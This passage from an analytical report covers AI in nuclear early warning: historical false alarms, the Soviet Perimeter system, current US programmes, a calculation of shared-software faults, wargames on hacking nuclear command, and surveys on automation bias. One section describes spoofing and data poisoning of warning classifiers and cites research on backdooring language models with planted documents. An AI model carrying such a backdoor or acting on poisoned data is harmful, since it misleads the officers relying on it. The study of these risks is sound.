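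The following June, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles on their way from submarines, then 220, then none, then more. Bomber crews started their engines. This time NORAD's screens showed no attack, and the sensors had detected nothing. The fault came back three days later, and engineers traced it to a 46-cent chip in a communications computer. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip sometimes turned a zero into a two, and nothing in the system caught the error.

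Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that during one of these alarms Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a report of 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the president, Gates wrote, when he heard that the other warning systems showed nothing. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 1979 or 1980.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for the Soviet warning satellites when the computer reported one American missile launch and then four more, all with the highest reliability rating. The cause was sunlight reflected off high clouds into a satellite's sensor at an angle its designers had not allowed for. Staff watching the satellite's images saw no missiles but could not rule them out, and ground radars would not detect a real attack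 for several more minutes. US-Soviet relations were tense because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and that he did not trust such a new system, though he also said he was only about 50 percent sure. Much of this account comes from his own interviews. His report was only one step in a longer process, and his superiors might have waited for the radars whatever he told them.

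In 1979 and 1980 the staff had independent sensors to consult. Slemon and Petrov relied more on background knowledge, which lowered their prior odds of an attack. Modern software would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. A simple error check, without any AI, would have caught the bad chip in 1980. A classifier might have recognised sunlit clouds if its training examples had included them, but in 1983 the developers did not know they needed such examples. A program that judged the 1979 data by how closely they resembled an attack would probably have classified them as one, because they were written to look real.

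Most false alarms ended much earlier. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated for the Senate, counted 147 occasions in 18 months when American staff held a conference to judge whether a signal might be a threat. This suggests that the checks worked well in peacetime. But the American alarms all came when few officials expected war, and nobody could have studied a case in which the checks failed and a nuclear war followed.

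### Perimeter and the proposal for an American equivalent

Petrov's superiors had reason to fear waiting, because a surprise attack might kill the people who could order retaliation. To address this risk, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985 and which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. According to people who worked on it, leaders had to activate the system in a crisis. Its sensors then monitored Soviet territory for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions, while other equipment checked whether communications with the General Staff still worked. If there were explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a version without a crew, but by most accounts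 the leadership rejected it.

The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Russia has kept secret how much it has changed the system since. Many discussions of AI and nuclear weapons mention Perimeter, including ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, but the system its builders described needs only fixed rules.

The case for Perimeter is that leaders have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning if they trust that retaliation will follow even after their deaths. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it did little to deter an American attack. Perimeter also moved the final decision to junior officers who would know almost nothing about what had happened outside. A cyberattack that cut the General Staff's communications would meet one of the system's conditions, but an intruder would also need real or faked evidence of nuclear explosions.

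In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American defence academics, proposed that the United States build a dead hand of its own. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between detection and impact, and might eventually leave a president no time to decide. An AI system would detect an attack, select a response that leaders had approved in advance, and direct the forces. An opponent who knew about the system could not hope to win by killing the president first.

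Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, but the system they propose would have to act on warning data before anything landed, so it would have been exposed to all four false alarms. American submarines at sea also give the president a way to retaliate later, which weakens the claim that a very short warning leaves no choice. Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, wanted AI almost everywhere else in the department but said he would pause on nuclear command. The ChinaTalk discussion with the former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire previews an argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not. Russia has a stronger incentive to automate because it keeps more of its force on land and has long feared a strike on its leaders, but its sensors would be no less fallible.

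### What AI would do, and how it could fail

No nuclear-armed government has publicly proposed letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the tasks under discussion, AI would support people, and some of these tasks extend existing automation. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. According to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, missile warning has relied on rule-based software, and planners have preferred systems in which the same input always gives the same output. Machine learning is attractive for tasks where nobody can write good enough rules, but the lack of such rules also makes it harder to test.

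Of the tasks proposed for AI, maintenance is the furthest from the launch decision. Colonel Ryan Rose of the US Space Force described the benefit at a 2025 conference, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). Software would search old maintenance data for trends, predict which equipment was about to fail, and help staff plan repairs and upgrades. It might miss a failing part or lead staff to send a healthy radar for repair at a bad moment, but technicians can usually check a prediction by inspecting the part. Good predictions might calm a crisis, because officials who expected a component to fail would be less likely to blame hackers when it did.

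AI for cyber defence learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags departures from it, which could expose an intruder sooner. However, a crisis also produces unusual traffic, as staff log in at odd hours and send far more messages. A burst of false alerts could persuade leaders that someone was attacking their command network. If the software can also isolate suspicious computers without human approval, a mistake might cut a link that carries launch orders. Such a tool needs wide access to the network it protects, so an intruder who took it over would gain that access, much as the SolarWinds hackers did through network management software.

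Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the US bombers and land-based missiles, suggested a related use at the same conference. AI would choose the fastest and safest path for a message from the president to the forces when signals were going in many directions and some were compromised. The AI would act after the decision had been made, but it could affect whether the order arrived. An attacker who learned how the software chose paths might steer messages onto a compromised one.

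Sensor classifications reach the president much more directly. Software sorts heat signatures, radar tracks and images into categories such as missile, decoy, satellite or cloud. A better classifier could find fainter missiles earlier, or reject a false signal before it reached a commander. Any classifier needs a threshold, and a lower one catches more real missiles but produces more false alarms. A new type of missile or an odd angle of the sun could still cause errors. Classifiers could also search satellite images for an opponent's mobile launchers. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* quotes Shanahan calling widespread AI tracking of other states' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing". Even an accurate classifier could frighten an opponent that relies on hiding its missiles.

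Data fusion combines the output of many sensors into one picture. NORAD's Pathfinder software draws on more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, according to Mishra and Reiner. Their data previously sat in separate systems, so operators could not see the whole and took longer to assess a threat. But a single picture can hide disagreement. In 1980 the mismatch between screens was a clue that something was wrong. If every headquarters had received the same corrupted picture from the same software, the officers would all have made the same mistake.

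Attack assessment interprets what the sensors detected, estimating how many missiles were launched, by whom and at what targets, and how certain those conclusions are. In a few minutes, AI could compare a launch with far more past tests and intelligence reports than an officer could. But a score of "95% confidence" might be poorly calibrated for a real nuclear attack, because the software's training data would include no such attack. If the software had already raised the score because of a political crisis, officials might also count the crisis twice by considering it again when they interpret the score.

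Some companies offer to predict an attack before the launch. The New Republic reports that a product from Rhombus Power, an American AI company, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That is 78%, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a product predicts rare events. A program that predicted "no nuclear attack" every day would so far have been right every time, but it would never warn of an attack. The company also told Politico that it had helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases that could have looked like nuclear preparations was something else. This claim comes from the seller, but if it is accurate, it is a good example of what assessment software could contribute.

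Of the tasks proposed for AI, planning and ranking options come closest to the president's decision. TWZ reports that General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command until December 2025, said he would like to be able to offer the president options within a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. Software could check which forces were available, match them to targets and estimate the consequences. It could also leave out an option, use outdated data, or rank options by a measure that suits the military task but ignores the chance of ending the war. A president with only a few minutes would probably focus on the top-ranked options, and wargames and surveys have tested how readily people defer to such advice. Faster planning would give the president more time to decide only if officials did not use it to ask for a faster decision.

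### Programmes, plans and inferences

The clearest case of new software in nuclear warning is Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution, or FORGE, which processes data from the infrared warning satellites. A Space Force squadron in Colorado accepted its second version for operations on 23 September 2025. The contractor, SciTec (2025), advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says that this makes the system more sensitive, so that it detects more and stealthier threats sooner, but its announcement gives no false-alarm rate. Space Systems Command, which bought the system, and Space Operations Command, which uses it, both describe faster and more accurate processing in their accounts but do not mention AI. The military therefore confirms that FORGE is in use, but only the contractor's publicity describes how much AI it contains and what that AI does.

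FORGE is also dual-use in both senses of the term, because it supports missile warning, missile defence, intelligence and civil environmental monitoring. The Space Force intends it to serve the existing warning satellites and several new constellations in different orbits. More satellites protect against the loss of one, but a fault in their common software could affect all of them. The ground radars would still provide a separate check if their data did not pass through the same code.

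The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, wants a broader system. Its request for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, closed on 24 September 2026. The software would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. Results must appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The software must assign events to particular actors and produce alerts with confidence scores, which could go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automated process, or straight into automated workflows. Bidders must also show how the software reached its results and where the data came from, and must let the government evaluate the training data.

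The request does not mention nuclear command. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) places it in the context of conventional missile defence, where crews in recent wars have had to decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. But the sensors and targets overlap with those of nuclear warning, so a tool the Pentagon buys for one could end up informing the other. The same overlap exists in the Missile Defense Agency's plan for better object classification. DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* (2025) reports that the plan includes new software for the upgraded early-warning radars, which are also used to detect nuclear attack. In October 2025 the agency was still surveying the market.

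| Programme or idea | Status | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE, United States | In operation since September 2025 | How much AI it contains and what the AI does |
| Pathfinder, NORAD | In use | How far nuclear assessment relies on it |
| AI for cyber defence of nuclear command, United States | Work under way | Whether it can act without approval |
| Decision support at Strategic Command | In development in 2024, by its commander's account | Almost everything, including current use |
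| Object classification for warning radars, United States | Market research in October 2025 | Method, supplier and date |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Request for proposals, September 2026 | Whether it will work, and any link to nuclear command |
| AI routing of launch orders | A general's suggestion, 2025 | Whether a programme exists |
| Predictive AI in US nuclear operations | Inferred from contracts and speeches | Whether it is happening |
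| Perimeter, Russia | Officially confirmed in 2011 | Current design, and any use of AI |

Strategic Command's statements have become more direct. Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not explicitly mention AI, whereas Cotton told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In the same statement, which Hays (2026) reproduces in *On the Precipice*, Cotton described opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that much of the adoption had still to happen. At the command's 2026 symposium, his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed AI integration among the Pentagon's modernisation efforts, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. The command is also inviting companies and universities into an alliance to develop technology for nuclear command.

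In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, think nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" while the Pentagon concentrates on intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work, though AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command is moving ahead. The New Republic, by contrast, argues in the same month that the predictive tools behind recent American operations are on their way to the nuclear forces. It cites remarks by commanders and several contracts, including a $200 million Air Force contract with Rhombus Power. The two views are compatible if AI reaches nuclear decisions mainly through ordinary intelligence work, the route that worries Shanahan.

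Evidence about other countries is much thinner. In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves room for AI in warning and planning. China is building up its early-warning satellites and radars and could include modern software from the start. Russia has developed Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo that would have to navigate by itself over very long distances, but it delivers a warhead and has no role in warning or in the decision to launch. None of the other nuclear-armed states has publicly confirmed a programme that puts machine learning into its nuclear warning or launch procedures. Because these states are secretive, the lack of confirmation is weak evidence that no such programme exists.

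### How much two alarms are worth

A shared layer of AI could remove much of the advantage of having two independent kinds of sensor, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose the odds of a nuclear attack on a given day are 1 to 100,000, and an infrared sensor raises an alarm on 99% of days with an attack and 0.1% of days without one. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is therefore 0.99/0.001, or 990. Multiplying the prior odds by 990 gives odds of about 1 to 100, so after one alarm the chance of an attack is only about 1%. Nearly all the alarms are false, even though the sensor is very good, because attacks are so rare.

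Suppose a radar with the same error rates also raises an alarm. If its errors are independent of the infrared sensor's, the officers can multiply the odds of an attack by 990 again. The odds become 9.8 to 1, or a probability of about 91%.

Finally, suppose that one AI program processes both streams of data, and that a fault in it produces an alarm on both channels on one day in 10,000 without an attack. The fault is ten times rarer than a false alarm from either sensor alone, but it makes a false double alarm about a hundred times more common, because two independent false alarms would coincide only once in a million days. The likelihood ratio for the pair drops from 980,100 to about 9,700, and the chance of an attack given both alarms falls to about 9%.

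| Evidence | Probability if there is an attack | Probability if there is no attack | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent alarms | 98% | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 91% |
| Two alarms through a shared AI layer | 98% | About 1 in 9,900 | About 9% |

These numbers imply an average of one real attack every 274 years and one false double alarm from the shared fault every 27 years. Separate sensors are supposed to prevent this kind of common-cause failure. Officers who did not know about the fault would think each double alarm was 91% likely to be real, when about ten in eleven would be false.

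Even if both sensors were otherwise perfect, the shared fault alone would keep the chance of an attack after a double alarm at about 9%. An attack would be more likely than not after a double alarm only if the fault occurred less often than about once in 114,000 days. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need roughly 340,000 independent trials without the fault. They could run many trials by replaying recorded peacetime data, but those trials would include few of the unusual conditions that might cause the fault.

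A third sensor that bypassed the shared software would help much more. Assuming it had the same error rates, the chance of an attack would fall from 9% to about 0.1% if it stayed silent and rise to about 99% if it also raised an alarm. The officers in 1979 in effect made this check when they asked the warning sites what they had detected.

If a crisis raised the prior odds of an attack to 1 to 100, even a double alarm through the shared layer would imply a 99% chance of attack, provided the fault stayed as rare as before. But the fault might become more common, because crises bring unusual military movements, overloaded networks and opponents with a motive to interfere. If it occurred once in 100 such days, the chance of attack would be about 50%. All these results depend on made-up inputs, and nobody has reliable figures for the prior odds or for how often a shared fault would occur. The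 calculation is mainly useful for showing which quantity a tester most needs to know.

### Corrupted data and AI as a target

Hackers could cause a shared fault deliberately, and AI gives them two ways to do it besides ordinary tampering with computers. In spoofing, they feed false signals to a sensor or data link while the system is running. In data poisoning, they alter the examples from which the program learns so that it later makes a particular mistake, such as raising a false alarm or failing to recognise a real missile.

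Spoofing one sensor could still fool a system that checks it against another if the fusion software uses the first sensor's alarm to interpret the second sensor's data. Suppose the software gives more weight to faint radar echoes once infrared satellites have reported a launch. This helps the radar find real missiles when the report is true, but a false infrared signal would also make the radar more likely to "confirm" the launch. An officer who saw both alarms would then not have independent evidence from the radar.

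Poisoned training data can create the same dependence much earlier. If developers train two classifiers on the same corrupted library of missile tests, both may make the same error, even if they run on separate computers and use different sensors. The classifiers could pass ordinary tests if the error appeared only under rare conditions. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that a few hundred planted documents could make language models of several sizes misbehave when a particular phrase appeared. The result suggests that a large volume of clean data may not offset the effect of a small amount of bad data. It does not show that anyone could poison a warning system's training data, because military data are harder to access than the public internet.

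Updates give attackers another way into a system. SciTec advertises that FORGE can be improved continuously while in operation, and the Defense Innovation Unit favours bidders who can automate the retraining and deployment of their models. Frequent updates let defenders repair flaws and adapt to new missiles. However, the version in use may differ from the one that was tested, and someone who compromises the supplier could reach the customer, as in the SolarWinds case.

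An accident could have a similar effect. The Defense Innovation Unit also favours software that can generate synthetic data or simulate threats. Simulated attack data caused the false alarm of 1979, and the lesson was to keep exercises separate from live warning systems. That lesson applies equally to a program that trains on simulated attacks and watches for real ones.

Neuman told the 2025 conference that if the data are corrupted, operators cannot know whether the output is sound, and concluded that a human must stay in the loop. His premise does not quite support his conclusion, because a person who sees only the corrupted program's output can detect the error no better than the program can. A human check helps if the person can look at data from outside the program, as the staff could in 1979 and 1980, and has time to do so.

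Developers may also struggle to tell whether an intruder has poisoned such a program's model or the model is simply bad at an unusual case, and they might have to retrain it on data they trust before anyone relied on it again. A hacker who enters missile-defence software to help conventional missiles get through could therefore leave the defender unsure of its nuclear warning as well, even after the defender removes the intruder. Switching the AI off in a crisis would be cautious only if the staff could still do the work without it.

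## Wargames and surveys with people

The value of a rule that keeps humans in charge of nuclear decisions depends on their judgement, and theories about escalation after an intrusion also rest on assumptions about that judgement. Researchers cannot test either in a real nuclear crisis, so they study how people respond to invented ones. They randomly assign participants to different versions of the same scenario, so a large difference in the average response probably comes from the detail they changed. Teams in a wargame may argue over a plan for hours, while each participant in a survey experiment reads a short scenario alone and answers questions about it.

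### A game about hacked nuclear command

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, report a wargame that 580 people played between May 2018 and May 2020. Teams of four to six acted as the cabinet of "Our State" and chose a head of state, ministers and advisers among themselves. Their opponent, "Other State", matched them in wealth, conventional forces and nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region of Our State, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, it invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. For each scenario, each team wrote a response plan in which it selected actions from a list of 16 and described its aims. Players then explained their choices in individual surveys. The exercise took about three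 hours.

The researchers told some teams that they had an exploit, a way to attack Other State's nuclear command through its computers. The exploit would probably work and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons, but nobody knew for how long. Some teams learned from intelligence reports that Other State had the same kind of access to their own nuclear command, and that it was unclear how to fix this vulnerability. Each team had only the exploit, only the vulnerability, both, or neither. The two briefings used almost the same words, so the wording would not explain any tendency among players to trust their own exploit more than they feared the opponent's.

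| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Planned to hack the opponent's nuclear command, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | A little over 30% of all teams without an exploit | None |
| Neither | 28% | (same figure) | None |

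None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, though they should have been the quickest to do so if fear of losing the deterrent pushes leaders to strike first. They were also the least likely to go on nuclear alert in the second scenario, when almost 90% of the teams with exploits did so. No team cited fear of hacking in its plan as a reason for nuclear use. In surveys, 60% of players on vulnerability-only teams said after the first scenario that the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48% said so after the second.

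The exploit had the opposite effect. Most teams that had an exploit used it in the second scenario, and many made it part of a counterforce campaign, which aims to destroy or disable an opponent's nuclear weapons before it can launch them. Schneider and colleagues found explicit counterforce plans from 43 teams in that scenario. Twenty relied on hacking alone, 19 combined hacking with other attacks such as air strikes, and four planned attacks without hacking. One team intended to disable Other State's nuclear command, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force a surrender. Some teams without an exploit also wrote one into their plans, although nothing in their briefing suggested they had one.

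This fits Gartzke and Lindsay's argument that secret access to nuclear command can lead a state to take a harder line than its opponent expects. It also shows the limits of mutual vulnerability as a restraint. In the first scenario, 45% of the teams that were not exposed used their exploit, and exposed teams used theirs about half as often. After the invasion the difference disappeared, and some exposed teams said they had to hack first because their own network might already be compromised. A mutual understanding that nuclear command is off limits might therefore fail in a severe crisis even if it holds in a mild one.

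The percentages are based on small numbers of teams. The sites listed in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* add up to 117 teams, two more than the total in the text, and 20 of them played only the first scenario. Nuclear weapons featured in 9% of the second-scenario games, or about nine teams. If half the teams had an exploit, all nine would fall in that half by chance only about once in 500 times, so the link with exploits is probably real within this game. The gap between 21% and 11% is a difference of only a few teams and may be due to chance. The difference in alerts during the first scenario is also weak evidence, because it is about 12 percentage points between teams with and without an exploit, with a standard error of roughly nine if the groups were equal in size.

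### From a hacked network to an automated one

Vulnerable teams did not strike first, but some planned to give up control over their weapons. They would either predelegate (authorise lower-ranking commanders in advance to launch under certain conditions) or let machines launch them. One team wrote that it would "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another wanted to disconnect its command network and bring it to "an autonomous level". A third would authorise junior commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its nuclear command, and would tell Other State so.

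The third team had in effect written a cyber red line and left its enforcement to officers who would know little about what had happened. A commander who loses contact with the capital may not know whether the cause is a cyberattack, a bombed telephone exchange or a broken computer. Published doctrine leaves leaders free to investigate before they respond, but this team's order would have removed much of that freedom.

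Automation can protect a government's ability to retaliate by making it depend less on an order that hackers could stop from reaching the missiles. Announcing the automation might also persuade the opponent that hacking is pointless. But the launch software would itself be a target, and its operators might be no better at finding its vulnerabilities. The players were replacing one uncertain system with another in which no human could stop a mistake.

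A government that sincerely promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons may come under pressure to break that promise if it thinks hackers have broken into its network. A rule on AI that ignores hacking leaves that pressure in place. Anything that makes nuclear command harder to disable, including restraint by opponents, makes human control easier to keep. Schneider and colleagues recommend less centralised networks, partly because an attacker who doubts that an exploit will work is less likely to build a campaign around it. Some players also considered replacing digital equipment with analogue.

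The evidence for this pathway is weaker than the evidence on exploits. Schneider and colleagues write that many vulnerable teams turned to predelegation or automation, but they give examples rather than a count, so it is unclear how much more often vulnerable teams did so than others. Teams in the game also did not have to build the automated system, and it could not fail because play ended once they handed in their plans.

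### What the game could not test

Teams faced no live opponent and made one set of decisions per scenario. This let the researchers compare teams under identical conditions but removed the exchange of moves that inadvertent escalation depends on. More than 80% of teams went on nuclear alert in the second scenario, for example, but there was no opponent who could misread the alert.

The players also knew more than a real cabinet would. They knew that the exploit had a high chance of success, and some learned that their own network had no vulnerability, which no government could establish. None of them had to decide whether a piece of malware was for spying or sabotage, whether damage to a shared radar was aimed at their nuclear forces, or whether a missile warning was false. The game therefore tests how leaders might respond to a known threat to their ability to launch, but it doesn't test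 Acton's main arguments about misinterpretation.

Some players on the vulnerable teams held back because they wanted to avoid nuclear war, and others because they doubted that their weapons would work. One of the doubtful players explained, "we didn't think we'd be able to". Players with these doubts might not hold back if a technician reported that the network was not compromised.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme exploit so that, if it made no difference, they could rule out hacking as a major influence. They concede that such a capability is unlikely unless a state has a highly centralised network with few backups. The exploit did make a difference, so the size of the effect with a more realistic one is unknown. However, the behaviour of the teams that invented an exploit suggests that leaders' beliefs about hacking may matter more than hackers' actual capabilities.

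The players were better stand-ins for leaders than most. Just over half were professionals with at least 15 years' experience, 16% had nuclear expertise and 15% had cyber expertise. They included naval officers, weapons laboratory staff, Indian and Pakistani experts who met in Bangkok, and a former head of state. But 71% were American, and few had advised a national leader in a crisis. The game held their attention well, with 97.5% answering questions about the scenario's content correctly, compared with 73% of survey respondents given the same scenario.

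Group discussion may have made the teams more cautious than some governments. One player, acting as head of state, reported being "overruled and impeached" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can overrule an American president on that decision, so the game may understate the risk in a country where one person decides.

### The cyber firebreak

Many players chose to hack because they considered it less escalatory than a visible attack. If the victims of cyberattacks agree, there may be what specialists call a firebreak between hacking and other kinds of warfare, named after the cleared strip that stops a forest fire from spreading. Sarah Kreps and Schneider tested for one in a survey experiment published in 2019, *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*.

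The research company NSI (2018) published slides by Schneider that set out a matching design. Members of the American public considered an attack on a US power plant in one of nine scenarios, which combined three means of attack (cyber, conventional and nuclear) with different effects, including economic damage and loss of life. Kreps and Schneider found that respondents were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects, even when the attacks killed people.

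This is awkward for standards based mainly on an attack's effects, such as those in the 2022 US review and the *Tallinn Manual*. If a government threatens to treat cyber and physical attacks alike, its own public may not support the threat, and an opponent who knows this may not believe it.

A power plant is a reasonable example of a system that civilians share with the military, but a poor substitute for nuclear warning or command. The damage to a power plant has already happened and can be measured, while a government that finds an intruder in its launch network fears what may happen next, which the survey did not ask about. Respondents' answers also committed them to nothing. Public opinion limits what leaders can do in a long crisis, but it would have little time to form after a missile warning.

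The firebreak could be dangerous if attackers rely on it too much. The survey measured how people react to a cyberattack on a power plant, while the game recorded what attackers expected when they hacked nuclear command. Players on vulnerable teams knew that Other State had access to their network but had not seen Other State use it. Neither study shows how a victim would respond after a cyberattack had disabled part of its nuclear command. In TNSR's May 2026 podcast interview *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, Schneider similarly said that there is little data on cyber operations and nuclear weapons together, so researchers extrapolate from cyber operations alone.

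The same problem affects the use of hacking as a signal. Some teams wanted to use their exploit to show Other State that they could defend themselves. Schneider wrote in slides from 2018 that wargames had produced no evidence that cyber operations are effective signals, because the other side has trouble connecting an action to its effect and may dismiss it as cheap talk. A team might disable a launch network as a warning, but the victim might mistake it for a breakdown or the first move of an attack.

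### Whether people accept a machine's advice

An officer who checks an AI warning system may accept a wrong answer (automation bias) or reject a correct one (algorithm aversion). Both errors have contributed to deaths in air defence. In 2003, malfunctions in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles helped cause two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after, by one account, rejecting a correct identification by the ship's computer.

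Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how ordinary people use such advice. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries in North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania, including China and Russia. Each person looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether they were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten test rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds to look and some features were hidden. In most test rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested and trained, and whether the advice was correct.

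People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Their estimated chance of switching after AI advice varied with their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20% for people with the least background, 25% in the middle of the range, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The description of the adviser mattered less, and calling the AI well tested raised the rate of switching by only 1.7 percentage points.

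Switching answers is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because the machine is meant to help people correct wrong answers. An additional analysis supports the researchers' interpretation. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. People with more background in AI therefore seem to have been more selective about which advice they took.

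The researchers ran the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and repeated it in May 2025 with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the right answer, the people from the original survey switched to a wrong answer that an AI had recommended in 9.0% of trials (143 of 1,592), compared with 3.9% (20 of 516) for the cadets.

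Those figures include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people followed bad advice. When Kahn and colleagues considered only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, their model predicted that 18.2% of the public and 8.3% of the cadets would follow it. The cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the young members of the public switched at nearly the same rate for both.

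Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, the two surveys were three years apart, and the public sample came from nine countries. Cadets scored much higher on the index of AI background, yet in the statistical model this index did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Something else about the cadets may have protected them, such as a habit of sticking to their first judgement.

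Kahn and colleagues counted 45.1% of the public's trials and 44.4% of the cadets' as algorithm aversion, meaning the rejection of correct advice. But the number of trials is about what one would expect if the count included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, people who were right from the start and saw no reason to switch were counted as averse. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, so the figures do not measure how often officers ignore good warnings.

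Nuclear warning differs from this task in ways that could make the error rate higher or lower. The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time, whereas a real warning system would be right on nearly every shift, mostly by reporting that nothing was happening. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate. The experiment also did not measure errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Warning officers could make fewer errors than the respondents because they have other sensors, colleagues and a telephone, while the respondents had one picture and a few seconds.

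Adding people to a decision helps catch wrong advice only if they judge it separately. If two cadets each had an 8.3% chance of accepting wrong advice and their errors were independent, both would accept it about 0.7% of the time. Officers who look at the same screen and hear each other's opinions could make the same mistake far more often, as could two sensors that send their data through the same software.

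### Threats that a machine would carry out

The wargame teams wanted automation mainly to protect their ability to retaliate. A government might also want it to make threats. Suppose Russia invaded Estonia and threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO came to Estonia's defence. NATO might not believe this, since carrying out the threat would invite a nuclear response and Russia's president could change his mind at the last moment. In War on the Rocks, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz argue that handing the decision to a computer could make such a threat more believable, because the leader would no longer have to choose to carry it out.

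*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested the idea with preregistered survey experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a crisis over Estonia in which Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier draft of the study, describes one version in which Putin would make the final decision himself. In another, he has ordered the military to turn on an automated launch system, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that it is on. The researchers chose a threat of at least one weapon because respondents might not have believed a threat of all-out nuclear attack, however Putin made it.

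The automated threat was more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, which supports the argument that giving up control can strengthen a leader's bargaining position. CERL's *Automation in nuclear launch systems may increase coercive power of nuclear weapons*, a summary from a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes both this advantage and a greater risk of nuclear war. The two are hard to separate because the threat gains credibility from a machine that nobody can easily stop, even if it misreads the situation.

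The members of parliament are closer to real decision-makers than the participants in most surveys, though few of them would be in the room when a prime minister responded to a nuclear threat. The larger problem is that respondents knew from the intelligence report that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to trust its spies or Putin's word. The researchers recognise that doubt about whether the system is on could weaken the threat. Russia could try to prove its claim by showing how the system worked, but that would help hackers find a way in, and a state has not really committed itself to launching if its opponent might be able to switch off the automated launcher.

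Together with the wargame, these surveys suggest that fear of hacking and the wish to coerce could both push a government toward automating launch. A state worried about hackers could describe an automated launcher as a defensive precaution and later use it to support an offensive threat. Its opponents could not reliably tell which purpose came first.

### A closer test of nuclear warning

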